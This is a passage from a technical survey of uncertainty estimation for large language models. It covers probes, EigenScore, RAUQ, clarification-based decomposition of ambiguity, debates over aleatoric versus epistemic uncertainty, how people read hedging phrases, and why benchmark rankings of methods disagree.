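Labelling answers requires reference answers, which can be expensive to collect. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) avoid the need for them by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a hidden state. For each training question, they have the model write one greedy answer and save a hidden state. They then sample ten answers at a temperature of 1 and compute their count-based semantic entropy.

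A threshold divides the questions into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group. The program chooses the threshold that minimizes the sum of squared differences between each entropy and its group's average. For entropies of 0, 0.33, 0.64, 1.61 and 2.30, the threshold falls between 0.64 and 1.61. A logistic regression then learns to predict the group from the hidden state.

Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question. Training takes 11 generations per training question, while ordinary semantic entropy takes ten extra generations for every question a user asks. The probe therefore uses fewer generations in total once users have asked about 10% more questions than the training set contained.

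The researchers tested probes that read the hidden state near the end of the answer and at the end of the prompt. The probes at the end of the prompt were slightly less accurate, but they let a system decline a question before it generates anything. With short answers, the probes near the end of the answer predicted high entropy with an AUROC between about 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. Later layers generally did better. With full-sentence answers, the best layer was more often in the middle of the network, perhaps because the last layers mostly carry information about the next word.

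Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe follows the model's uncertainty or some unrelated feature of the questions. They gave Llama-2-7B trivia questions together with a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimated probability of high entropy, which had mostly been around 0.9, also fell, although the probe's training data had included no such passages.

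On datasets like those used in training, the semantic entropy probes predicted wrong answers about as well as correctness probes, with average AUROC differences of less than 0.03 in either direction. On unfamiliar datasets, they ranked answers less accurately than methods that draw ten samples. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss mistakes that a model repeats in every sample.

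### INSIDE compares the hidden states of sampled answers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, still draw ten answers but compare their hidden states instead of their texts. This removes the need for an entailment model, though the user still pays for the samples. For each answer, the program takes the hidden state of the last token in the middle layer. It then builds a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how closely each pair of vectors varies together, and computes the EigenScore:

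$$E=\frac1K\log\det(\Sigma+\alpha I)=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\lambda_i$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers and the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma+\alpha I$. The constant $\alpha=0.001$ keeps the logarithm finite when two answers have identical hidden states.

For example, if two answers have vectors with a variance of 1 and a correlation of $c$, the eigenvalues are $1+c+\alpha$ and $1-c+\alpha$. The score is about −3.11 for identical vectors, −0.83 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0 for uncorrelated vectors. A higher score means more uncertainty, but the score has no natural scale.

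Repeated mistakes are a problem here too, because they produce similar hidden states. Chen and colleagues noticed many extreme values in the second-to-last layer and suspected that these make a model too consistent. As the model generated its answers, they cut off the highest and lowest 0.2% of values for each unit, judged against stored values from 3,000 tokens. This raised the AUROC of every method they tried it with, by at most 0.018.

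The choice of layer and token matters more. Layers near the middle did much better than the first and last ones, and the last token did better than an average over all tokens. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, includes a version of EigenScore that by default uses the last layer and averages over the tokens, so it does not test the method in the form that Chen and colleagues recommend.

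*D-Score* (2026) also uses the spread of hidden states, but measures it across the tokens of one text. It needs a single pass through the model and no samples or trained classifier.

### RAUQ follows attention to the previous token

RAUQ (Recurrent Attention-based Uncertainty Quantification) combines attention weights with token probabilities. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few heads usually attend strongly to the preceding token, and that this attention often drops when the model writes something false. For example, when asked what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait, Llama-3.1 8B answered a falcon instead of gloves and a dagger, and the attention of one head in layer 29 fell sharply at "falcon". The researchers suggest that the model was relying more on what usually comes next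 in such sentences than on the immediate context, but their measurements show only a correlation.

In each layer, the program picks the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then computes a confidence for every token:

$$c_1=p_1,\qquad c_i=\alpha\,p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the token's probability, $a_i$ is the chosen head's attention to the previous token, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Because each confidence $c_i$ includes the previous one, doubt about an early token carries over to later tokens, even if the model gives them a high probability. The layer's score is the average of $-\log c_i$, and the final score is the highest layer score in the middle third of the network.

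In the earlier example, the tokens of "It is Canberra." had probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the chosen head's attention is 0.8 at "is", 0.3 at "Canberra" and 0.7 at the full stop. The confidences are then 0.50, 0.50, 0.24 and 0.31, and the layer's score is 0.99. If the attention at "Canberra" were 0.8, the score would be 0.76, even though the token probabilities are the same.

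RAUQ needs no labels from the user. The researchers chose $\alpha=0.2$ on a small separate set of questions and kept it for all models without instruction tuning. For instruction-tuned models, they set $\alpha$ to 0.9 and replaced the token probability with a confidence based on token entropy. Attention then has much less influence on the score, so the falcon example may be a poor guide to how RAUQ works in a chatbot, because it comes from a model without instruction tuning.

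RAUQ adds very little computing time. On one graphics processor, generating an answer took an average of 1.16 seconds without it, 1.17 seconds with it, and 6.40 seconds with semantic entropy. On TruthfulQA, however, most of the wrong answers that RAUQ scored as certain were common misconceptions, which are also a problem for sampling methods.

### Each later stage can only lose information

Liang and colleagues give a general argument for reading internal states. They distinguish four points for observing a model's computation: the component outputs, the hidden state, the token probabilities and the meanings of the possible answers. Each point after the first can be computed from the one before it. The component outputs add up to the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities of strings with the same meaning add up to the probability of that meaning.

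Each step can lose information, because different inputs can give the same result. Many sets of component outputs have the same sum. Doubling every number in the final hidden state leaves the token probabilities unchanged, because the model rescales the vector before computing them. Grouping answers by meaning discards differences in wording. A method that starts from a later stage cannot recover what an earlier step removed, so an ideal method would do at least as well if it started from an earlier stage.

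The argument is about what information the hidden states contain, and a real method may be unable to use that information. To work out from the hidden states how a model's probability spreads over whole answers, a method might have to run the rest of the model many times, which a small probe cannot do. The lost information may also be irrelevant. For example, differences in wording usually don't matter when a user only wants to know whether an answer is right.

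Liang and colleagues tested how much the inner stages help in practice. They trained probes to predict correctness, starting with eight features based on the meanings of the greedy answer and 20 sampled answers, such as semantic entropy and the number of groups. They then added features from the other stages one at a time. The table shows the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Features given to the probe | TriviaQA | PopQA | MMLU |
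|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of the answers | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 |
| The above and token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 |
| The above and the hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 |
| The above and component outputs | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 |

The probe that scored 0.910 also used the features from the 20 samples, so it is not a single-pass method. The experiment shows that internal states add something to repeated sampling, but it does not show that they can replace it.

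The total gain of 0.039 on TriviaQA was smaller for the other two models, at 0.018 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.017 for Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning. One reason is that the sampled meanings already predict correctness well. Another is that the information lost between stages was of little use, because variation in wording within one meaning was only weakly related to correctness.

The researchers also split the hidden state into a part that strongly affects the token probabilities and a part that barely does. The second part predicted correctness well by itself, but adding it to the first improved the prediction very little, so the two parts largely contain the same information. The small gain from component outputs may be an underestimate, because averaging over the attention heads removed the differences between them. On MMLU, where every answer is a single letter, all the gains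 were close to zero.

Adding the hidden state helped most with detecting confident errors, which sampling tends to miss. Liang and colleagues removed the questions on which the model's token probabilities showed the least confidence, and repeated the test with increasingly strict cut-offs. The remaining errors were harder to detect with any set of features, but on the open-ended questions, adding the hidden state helped more as the cut-offs became stricter. The evidence is weaker at the strictest cut-offs, where fewer than 50 wrong answers remained.

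### Probes may learn the subject instead of the error

Liang and colleagues trained and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset. A deployed system will get questions that differ from its training data, and correctness probes can then do much worse. Kossen and colleagues compared them with semantic entropy probes on datasets that neither had been trained on:

| Model and type of answer | AUROC advantage of semantic entropy probes |
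|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, short | 0.105 |
| Phi-3 Mini, short | 0.099 |
| Llama-2-70B, short | 0.079 |
| Llama-2-7B, short | 0.077 |
| Llama-3-70B, full sentence | 0.062 |
| Llama-2-70B, full sentence | 0.022 |

According to the paper's main text, the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on the others, but according to a figure caption, they were trained on all but one and tested on the one left out. The difference matters for judging how varied the training data must be. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the size of the gap may differ for newer ones.

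Vazhentsev and colleagues found a similar pattern with RAUQ. Methods trained on labelled answers did slightly better than RAUQ on the kind of data they were trained on, but much worse on average on other data. Both papers propose an alternative to correctness probes, so their authors have a reason to stress this weakness, but they reached the same result with different methods.

Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn to recognize subjects on which the model does well or badly. Suppose a model answers 100 geography questions with 90% accuracy and 100 film questions with 30% accuracy. A probe that detects only the subject and gives every film question the higher uncertainty score has an AUROC of 0.81. If users then ask only about films, every answer gets the same score and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

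Semantic entropy probes can rely on similar shortcuts. Even probes on the first few layers of Llama-2-7B did very well on a set of biomedical questions. Kossen and colleagues think these probes were simply recognizing yes/no questions, which allow fewer answers and so tend to have lower entropy.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the question's text can show how much such shortcuts contribute. Ghosh and colleagues trained such a classifier on weighted word counts. In 9 of 11 factual comparisons, it did at least as well as a hidden-state probe at the earliest layer where the probe was useful. The probe at the best layer always beat the classifier, partly because the researchers had kept only combinations where some layer did so. An organization that trains its own probe can run the same comparison and can also test the probe on a subject left out of training. It will have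 to repeat both tests after changing the model, because a probe's weights fit the hidden states of one network.

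## Telling why the model is uncertain

A high uncertainty score shows that an answer is doubtful, but not what to do about it. Liu and colleagues say that users struggle to tell whether the uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question, missing knowledge or random decoding. If the question is ambiguous, the model should ask the user to clarify it, and if knowledge is missing, the model should search for it or abstain. Random decoding is easy to switch off, but doing so doesn't remove the doubt. If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.4, greedy decoding always returns "Canberra", even though the probabilities haven't changed.

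Few methods are designed to separate these causes. Of the 35 entries in Liu and colleagues' table of methods, only three address uncertainty in the question itself. Most of the others measure how doubtful or variable the output is, whatever the reason.

### Splitting the score by clarifying the question

In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) isolate the effect of ambiguity by changing the question. With their method, ICE, an LLM first writes several clarified versions of the question, each meant to have only one reading. The model under test then answers each version several times, and the program compares the results.

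Let $p_k$ be the distribution of answers to clarified version $k$, and $\bar p$ the average of these distributions over $K$ versions. With $H$ for entropy, the total splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{H(\bar p)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{disagreement between readings}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)}_{\text{doubt within readings}}$$

The first part, called mutual information, is large when the answer depends on how the input is interpreted. The second part is large when the model's answers still vary after the ambiguity is removed.

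*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. Suppose the clarified versions of the question name each film equally often, and the model only ever gives one of these two names.

| Once the question names the film, the model gives | Disagreement between readings | Doubt within readings | Total (nats) |
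|---|---|---|---|
| The right actor every time | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| The right actor 90% of the time | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Either actor half the time | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The total is 0.69 in every row, so the user can't tell from it what to do. In the top row, the user only has to say which film they mean. That wouldn't help in the bottom row, because the model lacks information about who was in which film, so the system should look up the cast or decline to answer.

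ICE calculates total uncertainty from the clarified versions, not the original question, which matters when a model settles on one reading. If the model answers "Scarlett Johansson" to the original question ten times out of ten, semantic entropy is zero, but ICE can still find the ambiguity by asking about each film.

Hou and colleagues call the first part aleatoric uncertainty and use the second to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that the second label departs from the usual definition and assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. That assumption fails for a coin toss, which Shorinwa and colleagues use to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty. The question of how a fair coin will land is unambiguous, so all 0.69 nats of uncertainty would be counted in the second part, even though no search or further training could reduce it.

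The researchers tested the first part on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of ambiguous and clear search questions, with GPT-3.5 as the model under test. The AUROC here measures how well a score separates ambiguous questions from clear ones. It was 0.717 when GPT-4 wrote the clarifications, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy and 0.550 for asking the model how ambiguous the question was. It rose to 0.898 with the dataset's own human-written clarifications, so the main difficulty is finding the possible readings. The score also depends on how often the clarifying model produces each reading. If nine out of ten clarifications name the 2016 film, the disagreement in the top row falls from 0.69 to 0.33, although the question is just as ambiguous.

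ICE needs only text access, but it multiplies the number of answers the model must generate. Sampling ten answers for each of four clarifications means generating 40 answers, plus extra calls to write the clarifications and group the answers.

### Some models know only one of the answers

Tang and colleagues argue that the right response also depends on which answers the model can give. They distinguish world ambiguity, the number of correct answers a question allows, from model ambiguity, the number of those answers that a particular model can give. If a model can answer only about the 2016 film, a question about which film the user means helps little, because the model could not answer if the user meant the other one.

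Their method, CircleClar, estimates which answers are within the model's knowledge. It prompts the model several times to list all plausible answers. For each listed answer, the model writes a clarified question for which only that answer should be correct, then answers the new question repeatedly. The system keeps the listed answer if it is the most frequent response and reaches a set frequency. If the system keeps no answers, it abstains. If it keeps one, it gives that answer, and if it keeps two or more, it asks the user to clarify.

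The researchers compared CircleClar with four earlier ambiguity scores, including ICE, on models ranging from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.5. Most of the earlier scores were little better than guessing at detecting model ambiguity. CircleClar was the best overall, both at this task and at choosing between answering, clarifying and abstaining. Putting the same decision rule in a prompt for the model to apply brought little consistent improvement over a general instruction.

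The test may favour CircleClar somewhat. The researchers counted an answer as known if the model could recover it from human-written clarifications, and this check closely resembles the method's own filter. A false answer that the model repeats consistently can also pass the filter.

In practice, the decision rule can also give users the wrong name. If a model has information about only the 2016 film, the rule has the system answer "Scarlett Johansson", even when the user meant the 1967 film. Naming the film in the answer would let that user notice the mistake.

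### The cause of the uncertainty changes how well scores work

ICE and CircleClar are designed to identify ambiguity, but most deployed scores are not. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested how ordinary scores change with the cause of the uncertainty. The researchers built 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about a language spoken in the Jammu region becomes ambiguous when "that region" replaces the name. GPT-5 drafted the questions, and human annotators checked them all. The ambiguous ones were the hardest to write, and annotators edited 218 of the 592 drafts and rejected another 26.

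The study covered 16 scores and five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4.1. A response to an ambiguous question counted as wrong unless the model asked for clarification or declined to answer. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio for five of the scores, averaged over the five models (higher is better).

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with ambiguous | All three types |
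|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Deg | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density measures how much of the sampled probability belongs to answers close in meaning to the main one. It was the best of the 16 scores on questions with one right answer but lost much of that advantage elsewhere. On average, all 16 scores did worse in each of the other three settings.

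The scores are too high when a question has several right answers, as in the earlier Super Bowl example. If four right answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.25 and a negative log-probability of 1.39, even though the model cannot go wrong. Ambiguous questions get scores that are too low, because the models tend to pick one reading and stick to it. Raising the threshold to accept more of the varied but correct answers would therefore also accept more answers to ambiguous questions.

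The effect differed between models. For Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, some scores did slightly better on questions with several right answers than on questions with one. The researchers suggest that smaller models may know only one of the valid answers and so repeat it. GPT-4.1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 on questions with one right answer, but only 0.63 on questions with several and 0.66 when the set included ambiguous questions.

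Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. These figures are weak evidence of how often a chatbot would ask, because the prompt required a one-sentence response containing only the answer. The study therefore shows how scores behave when a model has to give an answer, as it does in many automated systems.

The researchers also tested five text-only scores on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, with similar losses. When all three question types were mixed, stated confidence was the best score on both models, with a ratio of 0.542 on GPT-5.4 and 0.422 on GPT-5.6. The next best scores reached 0.385 and 0.277.

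### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers disagree about whether the older division into aleatoric (irreducible) and epistemic (reducible) uncertainty suits LLMs. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that this distinction breaks down when a model can talk to its user. If someone asks when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country, the question alone doesn't determine which date they want, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the model can ask which country they mean, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic. If the user doesn't know, it becomes aleatoric again. Liu et al. and Hou et al. classify ambiguity as aleatoric because they treat the question as fixed.

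Kirchhof and colleagues also find that experts' definitions contradict one another even in simple cases. Suppose a learner has narrowed the chance of a "yes" down to two equally plausible values, 0 and 1. Experts who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models consider it maximal, because the two predictions are opposites. Those who define it by the number of plausible models left consider it close to minimal, because only two remain. Experts also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data won't remove the error but a more flexible model will, so some experts call the error aleatoric and others do not.

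In practice, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates can also be hard to tell apart. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study of several uncertainty methods in which the two had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. Their example comes from image classifiers, so the result may not apply to a method such as ICE, which changes the question instead of the model.

In *Rethinking the Uncertainty*, Beigi, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that the traditional categories leave out human feedback during training and interaction with users. Their scheme classifies uncertainty by stage of the model's life, with a separate class for uncertainty about the quality of the generated text. Ou and colleagues call the traditional categories "too crude" and instead divide uncertainty by step of generation.

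These schemes can help a developer decide what to investigate, but they are less useful to someone looking at a single answer. Beigi and colleagues list the choice of training algorithm as a source of uncertainty, for example, but a user can't change it. In Ou and colleagues' scheme, uncertainty in the input and parameters carries through to the token probabilities and the decoding, so variation in the output doesn't point to a single source.

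The best defence of classifying uncertainty by source is that it can guide action. *Why Don't You Know?* limits itself to missing knowledge, multiple valid answers and ambiguity partly because each calls for a different response. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the old terms remain useful for communicating the rough purpose of a method and for choosing training data, provided that researchers define them. They recommend starting from the task, such as deciding when to abstain, and then choosing whichever estimates help with it. A system can follow that advice by acting on what it observes, without settling on a label:

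| Observation | Likely explanation | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Answers are steady within each reading but differ between readings | Ambiguous question | Ask which reading the user means, or answer each one |
| Answers still vary after clarification | Missing knowledge, or chance in the matter itself | Look up the fact, or abstain |
| Answers vary, but the question asks for any one example | Several valid answers | Check the chosen example, not its agreement with the others |
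| Answers agree across samples and readings | Knowledge, or a repeated mistake | Answer, or check an outside source if an error would be costly |

### What readers understand from a phrase or a number

Even a good score helps readers only if it is presented in a way that conveys the intended confidence. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, studied how people interpret hedging phrases in English, French, German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese. GPT-5 mini wrote answers expressing different degrees of certainty, and the researchers selected 80 in each language. Ten native speakers of each language gave a lower and an upper bound for how likely the AI seemed to think each answer was correct.

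The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English, 22 in Italian and 29 in Hindi. All three are at least twice as wide as the ten-point classes Kumaran and colleagues used for phrases such as "Likely". The researchers excluded people who gave very unexpected ratings to phrases meant to express high or low certainty, so ordinary readers may disagree more than these results suggest.

Language also made a difference. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher values to phrases meant to express low certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower values to phrases meant to express high certainty. Some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves, since each language had its own. Either way, a company that checks its chatbot's hedges in English can't assume that users of other languages will infer the same confidence from them.

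A percentage has a more precise meaning than a phrase, but it is useful only if it matches how often the model is right. Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Token probabilities had the best calibration, followed by sampling agreement, hedging phrases and stated percentages. The researchers scored the phrases by converting them into distributions based on the human ratings. On questions without answer options, phrases did better than token probabilities, but both were poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.49 for phrases and 0.54 for token probabilities.

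These results favour phrases over percentages as a measure of what the models know, but they don't show that people understand phrases better, because the researchers did not ask people to interpret percentages. Kirchhof and colleagues recommend numbers when another program will use the score, because a program can easily apply a threshold to a number. For people, they propose that the model explain which answers are possible, why it is uncertain between them and what would settle the matter.

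A reply to the snake question that names both films and both actors would help more than "50%" or "possibly Scarlett Johansson". Kirchhof and colleagues warn that such an explanation must reflect the model's own uncertainty, since a model could repeat a list of possibilities common in its training data. One way to check would be to compare the explanation with the model's answers to clarified versions of the question.

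## Comparing the methods: test results and why the rankings differ

Three of the surveys ran their own comparisons of uncertainty scores. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models*, a systematic review by Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2025), added a fourth. All four comparisons used TriviaQA, but their results favour different methods. Some of the disagreement comes from real differences between tasks and models, and some from mistakes in the correctness labels.

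### The best score changes with the dataset

Xia and colleagues tested 12 methods on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and sampled 20 extra answers per question for the methods that need them. The methods were stated confidence, P(True), perplexity, INSIDE, two entropies that don't group answers by meaning, four measures of agreement between the main answer and the sampled answers, and two versions of semantic entropy.

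| Dataset | Type of question | Strongest | Weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice | Stated confidence | Perplexity and INSIDE, close to guessing |
| SciQ | Multiple choice | Most methods did well | Perplexity, close to guessing |
| TriviaQA | Short free text | Entailment-based agreement (AUROC), count-based semantic entropy (AUARC) | Stated confidence and perplexity |
| GSM8K | Mathematics with written steps | Entailment-based agreement and both semantic entropies | INSIDE, worse than guessing |
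| SimpleQA | Short free text, very hard | Stated confidence and P(True) (AUROC), length-normalized entropy (AUARC) | Entailment-based agreement and count-based semantic entropy |

The methods that use entailment did best on TriviaQA and GSM8K, where a model can phrase the same answer in many ways. When GSM8K answers were ranked by either entailment-based agreement or semantic entropy, the most certain 20% were all correct. Recognizing paraphrases is no advantage on multiple-choice questions, because the answers hardly vary in wording.

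The same methods failed on SimpleQA, where rejecting the answers with the lowest agreement didn't improve accuracy. The format can't explain this failure, because SimpleQA also asks for short free text. Xia and colleagues suggest that these methods stop working when the model knows too little. A method chosen for its results on easy trivia may therefore fail on obscure facts, where users need it most.

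Perplexity did surprisingly poorly on multiple choice, given that earlier studies found token probabilities well calibrated on such questions. If the model answered in full sentences, averaging over the predictable words would have obscured its uncertainty about the choice itself. The comparison also used only one model, with 8 billion parameters.

### An average rank conceals large reversals

Ou and colleagues ran a larger comparison, testing 21 methods on five models with seven metrics. Sixteen apply when the model gives only an answer, and the other five need written reasoning. In the answer-only tests, Deg and EigV had the best average rank, followed by sequence probability. Stated confidence, P(True) and BSDetector came next. BSDetector combines agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of whether its answer is correct.

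The average covers two small Qwen3 models and two small Llama 3.2 models. It leaves out DeepSeek-V3, by far the largest model in the study, on which the researchers ran only seven text-only methods. The AUROC values on TriviaQA vary widely between models:

| Score | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 | 0.573 |
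| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 | – |
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 | – |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 | – |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 | – |
| Stated confidence | 0.577 | 0.731 | 0.604 | 0.518 | – |

Deg scores 0.24 higher than sequence probability on Llama-3.2-3B but 0.09 lower on Qwen3-4B. P(True) ranks first on Qwen3-4B, though it is no better than guessing on the Llama model. Someone who hosts a Qwen model and follows the overall ranking would therefore generate extra samples and get a worse score than token probabilities give without them.

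Deg ranked first on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters but does little better than guessing on DeepSeek-V3, so its rank on small models is a poor guide to how it would do on much larger ones. *Too Consistent to Detect* found that large models repeat more of their mistakes, which may explain Deg's poor result.

A method can also rank well and still be poorly calibrated. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-1.7B, Deg has an expected calibration error of about 0.50. The model got roughly one question in six right, but its samples agreed much more often than that.

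In the answer-only GSM8K tests, Qwen3-1.7B had to solve each problem without writing any steps, and it got about 2% right. At that accuracy, 14 of the 16 methods had an AUROC below 0.5. The results are also noisy because there were so few right answers, with margins of error of about 4 points for most methods. When the same model wrote out its reasoning, it got about 70% right, and Deg's AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.884.

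P(True)'s result in the answer-only GSM8K test on Qwen3-1.7B may not be comparable with those of most other methods. Its AUROC was 0.375, which is worse than guessing and would normally put the AUARC below the model's accuracy. Yet its AUARC was 0.126, several times the model's apparent accuracy. The answers used to test P(True) therefore seem to have been more accurate than those used for most other methods.

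The other concerns eccentricity, a graph score from the same paper as Deg and EigV. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was between 0.257 and 0.366 for the four small models, while Kang and colleagues got 0.809 and 0.817 on the same dataset with other models. An AUROC so far below 0.5 means the score contains information but ranks answers in the wrong order. The most likely explanation is that Ou and colleagues' program read the score with its sign reversed. Flipping the sign would give AUROCs of 0.634 to 0.743.

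On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the margin of error is 4 to 5 points for most methods, so small differences don't show which method is better. Some differences are larger. With Qwen3-4B, Deg scored 0.483, no better than chance, while BSDetector scored 0.757.

### Training data and help from other models

Kang and colleagues compared 16 methods on Llama-3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, using 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K. The table gives the AUROC for some of the methods.

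| Score | Llama-3 8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3 8B, GSM8K | GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | GPT-4o-mini, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| SAPLMA | 0.850 | 0.815 | – | – |
| SAR | 0.804 | 0.768 | 0.835 | 0.764 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| Stated confidence | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Multi-LLM Collab | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.778 | 0.933 |

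LARS, a scoring model that uses token probabilities, and SAPLMA, a probe on hidden states, are both trained on labelled answers. They lead in three of the four columns, with LARS leading alone where hidden states are unavailable. Their advantage may shrink on unfamiliar questions, as it did for the trained methods in the RAUQ tests.

Multi-LLM Collab, which uses other language models, scores 0.933 on GSM8K, the highest figure in the study. The score may be high simply because the other models can solve the problems, which is useful to a buyer but different from measuring the first model's uncertainty.

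Stated confidence scored 0.759 on Llama-3 8B and 0.836 on GPT-4o-mini, where only LARS did better on trivia. It also did best on both models in a test on biographies, with 0.698 and 0.717, though all the methods scored within a narrow range. The weak results for stated confidence in small models therefore don't necessarily apply to larger ones.

Kang and colleagues found that SAR ranks answers better than semantic entropy on these questions, but they did not test whether either beats plain perplexity or sequence probability, which require almost no extra computation. They also did not test Deg or EigV, which performed best in Ou and colleagues' study. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, 300 of them answered wrongly, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% margin of error of about 0.03, so eccentricity's 0.809 and semantic entropy's 0.799 on Llama-3 8B are effectively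 tied.

None of the four comparisons includes a GPT-5 or GPT-6 model, or any version of Claude or Gemini. The nearest evidence comes from *Why Don't You Know?*, where stated confidence did best on GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6. This agrees with the result for GPT-4o-mini on trivia, but a test of five scores is weak evidence for a general rule.

### One model and one dataset, with opposite results

Abbasli and colleagues tested six models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Xia and colleagues had found stated confidence to be the best of 12 methods for that model on TruthfulQA, but in the review by Abbasli and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.161, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

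The tests differed in at least three ways. Xia and colleagues used the multiple-choice version of the questions, while the review had the model answer in free text. Xia and colleagues asked for the model's confidence in a second prompt, while the review asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high" after step-by-step reasoning. One study used an LLM to judge the answers, while the other used the word-overlap measure BLEU, with a threshold of 0.3, and also compared exact matches.

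The last difference looks the most serious. When GPT-4 answered TriviaQA questions directly, its answers had an average BLEU score of 0.721. When it reasoned first, the average fell to 0.051. As Abbasli and colleagues acknowledge, BLEU penalizes text that is much longer than the reference answer, so the lower score does not show that GPT-4 got more questions wrong. The AUROC of the model's sequence likelihood also fell, from 0.789 to 0.572, but we can't tell from these figures how much of that fall is due to the labels.

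The review reports that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to observed accuracy, reduced Llama's calibration error on TriviaQA from 0.046 to 0.013. After scaling, the AUROC was 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, and the Brier score was 0.249, close to the 0.25 that results from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5. The fitted curve seems to have been nearly flat, which made the scores well calibrated but useless for choosing between answers.

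### Random label errors and biased ones

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that label errors can change which method ranks first, depending on whether the errors are related to the uncertainty score.

Suppose a share $a$ of the answers labelled right are really wrong, and a share $b$ of those labelled wrong are really right. If the mistakes are unrelated to the score, a true AUROC of $A$ appears as

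$$\tfrac12+(1-a-b)\left(A-\tfrac12\right)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 10%, a true score of 0.80 appears as 0.74 and a true score of 0.70 appears as 0.66. Every method's score moves towards 0.5, but the ranking stays the same.

The order can change when the same property affects both the score and the labels. Length is the clearest case, because sequence probability penalizes long answers and so does ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE, in its usual form. Suppose a model gives 60 right and 40 wrong answers, half of each short and half long, and the automatic judge rejects 20 of the 30 long right answers:

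| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Right, labelled right | 30 | 10 |
| Right, labelled wrong | 0 | 20 |
| Wrong, labelled wrong | 20 | 20 |

A score based only on answer length, with long answers marked as uncertain, has a true AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance. With these labels, its measured AUROC is 0.71, so it ranks above a score with a true AUROC of 0.80 and no connection to length, which gets 0.70.

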